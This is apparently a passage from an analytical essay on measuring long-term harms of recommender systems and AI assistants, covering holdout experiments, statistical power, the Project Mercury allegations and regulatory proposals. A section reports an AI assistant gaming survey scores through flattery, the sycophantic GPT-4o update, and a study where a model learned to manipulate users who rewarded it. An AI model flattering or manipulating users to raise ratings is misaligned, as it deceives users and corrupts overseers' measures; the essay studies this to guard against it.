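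A study may fail to detect a difference between subgroups even when there is good reason to expect one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* predicted that the sleep campaign would change recommendations most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but even with 200,000 users, no group differed significantly from the people who had seen the most celebrity content.

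#### Looking at the spread

Comparing subgroups doesn't help if nobody knows what separates the people who move one way from those who move the other. If a feed pushes a random half of its users 0.3 SD to the left politically and the other half 0.3 SD to the right, the mean doesn't change, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) rises from 1 to 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. If the feed instead pushes everyone 0.3 SD further in the direction they already lean, the variance rises to about 1.57, assuming views follow a bell curve.

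A panel makes such changes easier to find, because researchers can measure how much each person's answers moved. If first and last answers in the holdout correlate at 0.8, the variance of the changes is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.40. The random pushes would raise this to 0.49, an increase of 22%, compared with 9% for the final answers alone. Detecting it would take roughly 760 people per group instead of about 4,200. The panel would also show whether people had swapped sides, even if the mean and spread of final answers stayed the same. However, answers can also vary more because people with the system fill in the survey carelessly, so researchers should check for that before concluding that views have changed.

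### When nobody asks the right question

The sleep-reminder experiment measured how long people used the app, but not how long they slept. Asking about many outcomes can help fill gaps like this, but then false alarms become a problem again. With 40 outcomes and no real effects, two will appear significant at the 5% level on average.

The Bonferroni correction, the strict method applied to the re-ranking experiment's ten outcomes, would lower the threshold here to 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. Researchers would then need about twice as many people to keep the same chance of finding a given effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × i/40, where *i* is its place in the order, and accepts that result and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of findings that are false to about 5%,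 at least when the tests are independent. The method suits a company looking for unexpected harms, provided the company retests the findings in its next survey.

Researchers can also combine related questions into one index and test only that, as Braghieri and colleagues did with questions on conditions ranging from depression to anorexia. An index helps detect a small change across many answers, but it can miss a larger change in one. If a system moves one answer out of ten by 0.2 SD, and the answers correlate at 0.4 on average, the index moves by only 0.03 SD. Researchers should therefore test the separate questions too, correcting for multiple comparisons.

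Researchers can't write survey questions about effects they haven't imagined, so it helps to let people describe what changed in their own words. The Bradford researchers have chosen anxiety as their main outcome in advance, but they will also interview about 30 pupils whose use they restricted, in the final week and again six months later. The British government commissioned Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a qualitative study of teenagers under three kinds of restriction, including a limit of 15 minutes a day.

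Interviewing only the restricted pupils can't show how many other pupils would have reported the same changes. In a holdout, a company could ask both groups what had changed in their lives over the past year, and have readers sort the answers into themes without knowing which group each answer came from. If "I cook less with my mother" came up twice as often among people with the assistant, the next survey could include a question about it. But people can only report changes they have noticed, and someone who has slowly lost touch with a friend may not have noticed.

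### When the effect is slower than the study

An assistant might take years to weaken a skill or a friendship. If the gap between an effect's current size and its long-run size halves every two years, only 29% of the effect will have appeared after one year. A long-run effect of 0.10 SD would be about 0.03 SD at that point, and researchers could easily miss it.

A company can rarely keep a holdout for a decade, but it can easily keep a list of who was in it. If it has permission to contact both groups again, it can survey them years later, even if everyone has had the feature since. The survey would then compare people who got the feature early with people who got it late, so it would miss any effect that had since become as large in the late group. Braghieri and colleagues mention a similar study by Armona (2019), which used the dates when Facebook reached each college to study former students'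 jobs more than ten years later.

### Reading a null result

Suppose a company withholds its AI's memory feature from a random group of users for a year and finds no difference in life satisfaction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03 SD. If the people who answered the survey are like those who did not, the company can be fairly confident that giving memory to one more person, when most people already have it, changes that person's life satisfaction by no more than 0.03 SD on average within a year. This limit covers the combined effect of all the ways memory affects its own user, listed or not.

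Larger harms are still possible if some of the problems above apply:

| What may be true | Largest harm consistent with the interval |
|---|---|
| None of the problems applies, and everyone reacts alike | 0.03 SD |
| The holdout receives 60% of the effect through other people | 0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075 SD |
| 70% of the holdout uses a rival's memory feature with the same effect | 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.10 SD |
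| Only 29% of the effect has appeared so far | 0.03 / 0.29 = 0.10 SD |
| Memory affects only 10% of users | 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.30 SD for each of them |
| Memory harms 10% of users, and the other 90% gain 0.05 SD | (0.03 + 0.045) / 0.1 = 0.75 SD for each of those harmed |

Spillover and rival use also compound. With 60% spillover and 70% of the holdout using a rival, the largest harm consistent with the interval is 0.03 / (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.25 SD. A company that reports a null result should therefore publish the confidence interval with its best estimates of spillover and rival use, so that readers can do this calculation.

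For some kinds of influence, a null result sets no limit on the size of the effect. If the holdout receives the whole effect through other people, *s* is 1 and the measured difference is zero however large the effect is. If holdout members used the feature before the experiment, any influence that persists after removal is present in both groups. A precise null result for life satisfaction does not rule out a large change in political beliefs if the survey had no questions about them.

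## Who runs the measurement and what happens when the results matter

A null result is reassuring only if readers trust whoever produced it, which is usually the company whose product is being tested. That company selects the holdout group, writes the survey questions, analyses the answers and decides whether anyone else sees them.

A company can mislead people without falsifying anything. Suppose a feature lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD, and the company runs a series of honest studies of it, each with a standard error of 0.05 SD. Every study has some flaw, so the company can always find a respectable reason to abandon one. If it abandons the half with the worst results and publishes the rest, the published studies will show an average harm of only 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.01 SD, because results in the better half of a bell curve average 0.8 standard errors above the middle.

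The same conflict of interest affects what a company does with a finding it accepts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that a former Meta data scientist testified to a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026. The witness said the company had cited core metrics in rejecting a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default. This is one witness's account, but any company with a holdout could face the same choice.

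### Project Mercury

The best-known accusation of burying results concerns Project Mercury, a study Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen on what happens when people leave Facebook. The accusation comes from lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the lawyers date the project to 2020 and quote internal documents in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. They allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the "existing media narrative" for the result, while a staff researcher insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. They also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

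After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, by critics of social media, adds that Meta planned a randomised trial in which people would leave both Facebook and Instagram for a month. The finding about one week came from pilot tests. Meta's staff reportedly thought the design was much better than those of earlier studies.

Meta denies burying the study. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped it because the method was flawed. In posts quoted by LegalReader, he said that Meta had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, which arise when people feel better because they expect to, but that a pilot showed the design did not work. In his view, the pilot found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

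This is a reasonable objection to the pilot, since the participants knew they had left Facebook. The reported finding is also unsurprising. In an experiment Meta helped run, Allcott and colleagues found that people's emotional state improved slightly when they left Facebook for six weeks. Meta's part in that experiment is evidence that it doesn't suppress all such research.

It is a weaker reason for stopping, because Meta could have addressed it in a way outside researchers can't, by withholding part of the product from a random group without telling them and then surveying everyone. Meta also has a lot of control when it works with outside researchers. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's research partnership on the 2020 election, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the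 agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

No court appears to have decided whether the lawyers' account of Project Mercury is right. In July 2026 the claims had not been tested at trial and most of the underlying documents were not public, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*. Several states took Meta to trial in Oakland that August over harm to teenagers, but Meta settled before the fifth day and admitted no wrongdoing. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* notes that the settlement leaves the school districts' claims unresolved. A Los Angeles jury's verdict in a separate case in March doesn't establish why Meta stopped the study. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media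 depression trial* (2026).

A company that expects its research findings to end up in court has a reason not to do the research. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes newly unredacted files in which Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. A senior Meta data analyst also told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

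### When the survey becomes the target

A company can also spoil a good measurement by training a system to raise survey scores, because the scores then gradually stop measuring what they used to.

Suppose each version of an assistant gets a survey score that is the sum of its real benefit to users and the effect of its flattery. The two vary independently between versions, each with a standard deviation of one point. If the company tests 100 versions and launches the one with the highest score, that version will score about 3.5 points above average, and on average half of that lead will come from flattery. If the standard deviation of flattery is two points instead, the average lead will be about 5.6 points, with 4.5 from flattery and 1.1 from benefit. Training can make the problem worse because it searches through far more than 100 possibilities.

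A system can also raise its average score by losing its critics. Say that half of a company's users are easily pleased, and 90% of them report being satisfied, while only 50% of the others do. The average is 70%. If the product drives away half of the harder-to-please users, the average among those who remain rises to

(50 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5) / 75 = 77%

although nobody is more satisfied than before. A holdout can reveal this if the company also surveys people who have left. Averages can hide the reverse problem too. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval, it learned to manipulate only the small minority who rewarded it for doing so, which would hardly affect an average.

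#### What OpenAI changed after the GPT-4o update

A short test can miss the same problem as the training if both use the same measure. OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both training and testing the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI said that it launched the update anyway because users who tried it had responded well, and that this was the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when the metrics look good, and to try some models on volunteers first.

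These changes would probably catch another model that flattered people as crudely as that one did. But they mostly cover how the model behaves before release, not how its users change afterwards.

#### Keeping some answers out of training

The safest rule would be never to train on outcome data or use it to set product targets. But that rule would also stop the company from using the data to fix problems. If surveys showed that an assistant's memory feature makes people lonelier and nobody were allowed to act on this, the company would have wasted the time users spent answering.

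Using the scores for even an occasional decision partly selects for flattery. In the example with equal variation, choosing the better-scoring of two versions raises benefit by about 0.4 points on average, and flattery by the same amount. One such choice may be worthwhile, but after ten, if the gains add up, flattery has risen by about four points. Ignoring the scores would avoid this but give up the real improvements too, so whether a company does better to follow them depends on how much harm the flattery does.

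A company can reduce this conflict by using different questions for different purposes. It might train on ratings of individual AI responses, use a loneliness scale only to decide whether to withdraw a feature, and leave a third set of questions to an outside team whose results product staff do not see until the end of the year. If ratings rise while the outside team finds that users see less of their friends, the company knows that the ratings have become a poor guide. YouTube checks its satisfaction model against survey answers kept out of training, which tests whether the model predicts the answers but not whether the answers still reflect what is good for people.

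Keeping the data away from the algorithm achieves little if staff earn bonuses for raising the same metric. In *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore wants platforms to publish the metrics they use to evaluate the teams that design recommenders. It also wants an auditor to check the published metrics, because a platform could easily publish different ones from those its managers use.

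### The *Better Feeds* proposal

The institute's plan for holdouts is the most detailed public proposal for making companies measure long-term effects. A platform would start a new holdout every year and run each for at least 12 months. Users in the holdout would keep the version of the product they had at the start, while everyone else received the year's changes.

The only exceptions are changes that aim specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts or worsening eating disorders, without raising engagement or revenue. Both groups would get these. Without the revenue condition, a company could call a profitable change a safety measure and keep it out of the comparison.

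At a minimum, the platform would have to measure three things in both groups:

- retention, such as the share of people still active daily after one, six and 12 months
- users' good and bad experiences and their satisfaction, through surveys or interviews
- broader benefits or harms, such as changes in wellbeing or conflict

It would publish the combined results, the size of the holdout and how it chose its members. An independent auditor would examine the experiment every year.

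The holdout should resemble the whole user base in age, region and level of use, but with extra members from groups at greater risk, such as minors and the heaviest users, because an ordinary holdout contains too few of them. If a platform has 100 million users and a 1% holdout, only 1,000 people in the holdout will be among the heaviest 0.1% of users. If 4.3% of them answered a survey, the response rate among people who saw Facebook's survey on ads, the platform would get 43 answers, and the smallest effect it could detect would be about 0.43 SD. Putting 10% of these heaviest users in the holdout would raise that to 430 answers and lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.14 SD. Analysts would then give the overrepresented groups less weight when estimating the average for everyone.

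The proposal has two weaknesses. First, like any frozen snapshot, the holdout leaves out the effects the product was already having on people when the holdout began, and starting a new holdout every year doesn't fill that gap. Second, each platform chooses its own measures of wellbeing and conflict, so it could choose those least likely to move, though the institute says platforms should address common harms and use measures that outside researchers have validated.

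Publication also gives companies a reason to optimize for the results. The institute intends this, since it expects companies to design better products when they have to show that a year of changes left people more satisfied. But companies could also learn to get users to report more satisfaction without making them more satisfied. A regulator could make this harder by adding a few survey questions that the company does not know in advance.

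#### How a neglected holdout flatters the live product

If the company stops maintaining the frozen version, the holdout's experience will get worse for reasons unrelated to the year's changes. The institute gives the example of models that predict which posts are relevant. Engineers regularly retrain these models in the live product, and if they forget to retrain them for the holdout, its members will see increasingly stale recommendations.

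Imagine that a year of updates lowers life satisfaction by 0.03 SD, and that neglect lowers it by 0.04 SD in the holdout. The comparison then shows

−0.03 − (−0.04) = +0.01 SD

and the company can report that its updates made people slightly happier. It could also neglect the holdout on purpose. This is why the institute wants the auditor to examine both versions of the recommender and who is in each group, not just the final figures. Retraining dates, loading times and the accuracy of predictions in each group would be sensible places to start.

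Freezing the holdout's version is harder with an AI assistant. A year-old model may be so far behind its rivals that people in the holdout leave or use a competitor for anything difficult. The company could give the holdout new models and withhold only memory or a warmer personality, but it would then measure only the effects of those features. If it trains a new model's abilities and personality together, it may be unable to update the abilities without also changing the personality.

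### Cost, trade secrets and speech law

Long holdouts cost money, teams have to wait a year for an answer, and early results may make a good change look like a failure. These are weak objections for large platforms, because many already maintain holdouts and would mainly have to pay for surveys and an audit. They are stronger for small platforms, because detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 8,700 survey responses from the holdout, or about 200,000 holdout members at a response rate of 4.3%. A company with a million users would have to freeze the product for a fifth of them, so a legal duty to run long holdouts should probably apply only to large companies.

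Trade secrets are easier to protect. A platform can publish the difference in satisfaction between two groups without revealing what it changed during the year. The institute proposes that platforms publish only which quarter of the range each weight in a ranking formula falls in. It would also let authorities keep some team metrics confidential when those metrics reveal product plans.

Speech law is the most serious obstacle in the United States. *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) warns that forcing a platform to rank posts differently for some users, even for a temporary experiment, could violate the First Amendment. A compulsory freeze seems open to the same challenge. The institute wrote its main proposals with American law in mind and recommends compulsory measurement of harm to at-risk groups only for other countries.

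Settlements offer a way around this. Critics say that some of the changes Meta accepted in August 2026 would have been unconstitutional if a law had imposed them, but a company can agree to them voluntarily. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes a free-speech advocate who considers the constitutional questions about the settlement largely closed. States could also ask for a holdout through a settlement, but users who object to the terms may have no way to challenge them.

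Thorburn and colleagues also warn that a duty to publish experiments may discourage companies from running them. Requiring companies to run a holdout with certain minimum measures partly solves this. Thorburn and colleagues would go further and let outsiders start experiments. A scientific body would choose the proposals, and platform engineers would help carry them out. An ethics board would review each one, and participants would usually have to consent.

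### What laws and settlements require

European law gives outsiders more access than American law does, but it doesn't require a long-term holdout. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. According to Thorburn and colleagues, the EU's guidance allows auditors to carry out tests, including experiments. In 2024 they thought it was unclear whether auditors would use this power to run randomised trials.

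Article 40 requires platforms to give researchers data, and since October 2025 vetted researchers have been able to apply for data that is not public. Thorburn and colleagues think the article probably covers the results of experiments a platform has already run, but not data that would require a new experiment. Researchers also have to know that an experiment exists before they can ask for its results, and they can't get survey results from a platform that has never surveyed its holdout.

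The US state of Minnesota passed a law requiring platforms, from July 2025, to release the results of their experiments, although Thorburn and colleagues doubted it would survive in court. The law covers only experiments that companies choose to run. Regulators in Britain and Australia survey the public without help from platforms, but their surveys don't use random assignment.

Meta's settlement with the states provides more access. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor will be able to see raw data and internal documents and to question staff. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The public will see executive summaries, while the full reports apparently stay confidential.

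The auditor will evaluate how Meta carries out the agreed changes, and the published accounts of the terms mention no holdout. Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day, block access at night and hide the number of likes by default. If teenagers' wellbeing improves, the improvement alone won't show which change helped, or whether it would have improved anyway. The states could have learned much more by having Meta introduce the changes one at a time, in a random order across states.

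Meta voluntarily gives outside researchers Instagram data in a pilot described in its *Other research tools and data catalogue*. The data come from people who have consented, and Meta chooses neither the researchers nor their questions. The pilot follows the model of registered reports, in which a journal judges a study by its plan before anyone knows the results. This protects unwelcome findings from being abandoned, but the pilot supplies user data rather than a randomised holdout.

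### What AI companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published results from any long-term holdout for their assistants. They may have run some privately, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to judge how the assistants have affected people.

They do publish research on narrower questions. OpenAI took part in the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, in which every participant used a chatbot. Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation tested whether conversations changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but not the effects of a year of ordinary use. Anthropic has analysed how often people turn to its assistant, Claude, for emotional support and companionship. Such an analysis can't show whether someone who confides in Claude would otherwise have called a friend.

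A company unwilling to publish results could start by publishing a list of its holdouts. For each, it would state what it withholds, from how many people, since when, and which outcomes it measures. Researchers and regulators would then know what to ask for, and they would notice if a holdout disappeared from the list.

### After an alarm

When a holdout suggests that a feature is harming people, the company should first check whether the result is real. Suppose that one in ten of the outcomes it tests has changed, and that its survey detects 80% of changes but raises a false alarm for 5% of unchanged outcomes. Out of 100 outcomes, the survey will produce an average of eight true alarms and 4.5 false ones, so an alarm has a 64% chance of being real. If a second, independent survey finds the same change, the probability rises to 97%.

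The second survey should not repeat any bias in who answered the first. The company could contact people by email, pay them to respond and include those who have left. It should also check that the holdout has been working properly, since a fault in the frozen version can create a difference or hide one.

#### Finding the component responsible

The next step is to switch off parts of the feature for random groups. In Project Daisy, Facebook and Instagram changed a single component by making like counts less visible. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) explains that they introduced the change in November 2019 to relieve teenagers' stress about likes, although internal documents suggest that they also hoped to improve the company's reputation. If leaving Facebook does reduce social comparison, as the Project Mercury pilot allegedly found, hiding likes from a random group could test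 whether likes are part of the reason. But one person's likes also affect their friends, so a test on individuals could miss some of the effect.

Switching off one component at a time can be misleading. Take an assistant with a memory and a warm manner that together make people 0.06 SD lonelier. The table shows two invented cases, with the increase in loneliness compared with having neither component:

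| Version | Each component needs the other | Either component is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and warm manner | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Memory only | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Warm manner only | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, removing either component almost solves the problem, so the company can keep whichever one users value more. In the second, removing either one achieves nothing, so a company that tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the problem. The company therefore needs all four groups, an arrangement called a factorial design. It is efficient because everyone in the experiment helps to estimate the average effect of each component. Detecting whether one component changes the effect of the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

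Influence can persist after a component is removed, so the company should run this experiment on new users, or on holdout members who agree to try one component at a time.

Knowing which component causes an effect also doesn't explain how it does so. Memory might make people lonelier because it helps the assistant flatter them more skilfully, or because it makes the assistant's advice good enough to replace a friend's. To test these explanations, the company could keep memory but train one version to stop taking the user's side in quarrels. If loneliness stays as high with that version, flattery of this kind is probably not the main cause. Users' answers to open questions about what has changed in their lives may then suggest another.

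#### Deciding whether to withdraw the change

The company can act before it understands the cause. If the possible harm is serious and the feature is easy to switch off, the company should switch it off while it repeats the survey. A small effect from a feature that many people rely on may justify waiting for the second result. The company should write down its thresholds for acting or waiting before it sees any data, and someone whose pay does not depend on engagement should make the decision.

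The company can also withdraw the feature from a random half of users first and from the rest a few months later, unless the harm is too serious to justify the delay. Comparing the halves would show how quickly people recover, and comparing the first half with the original holdout would show how much harm remains. If people in the first half are still lonelier than the holdout six months after losing the feature, withdrawing it has not undone the harm, and the company should tell them what it found and offer help.
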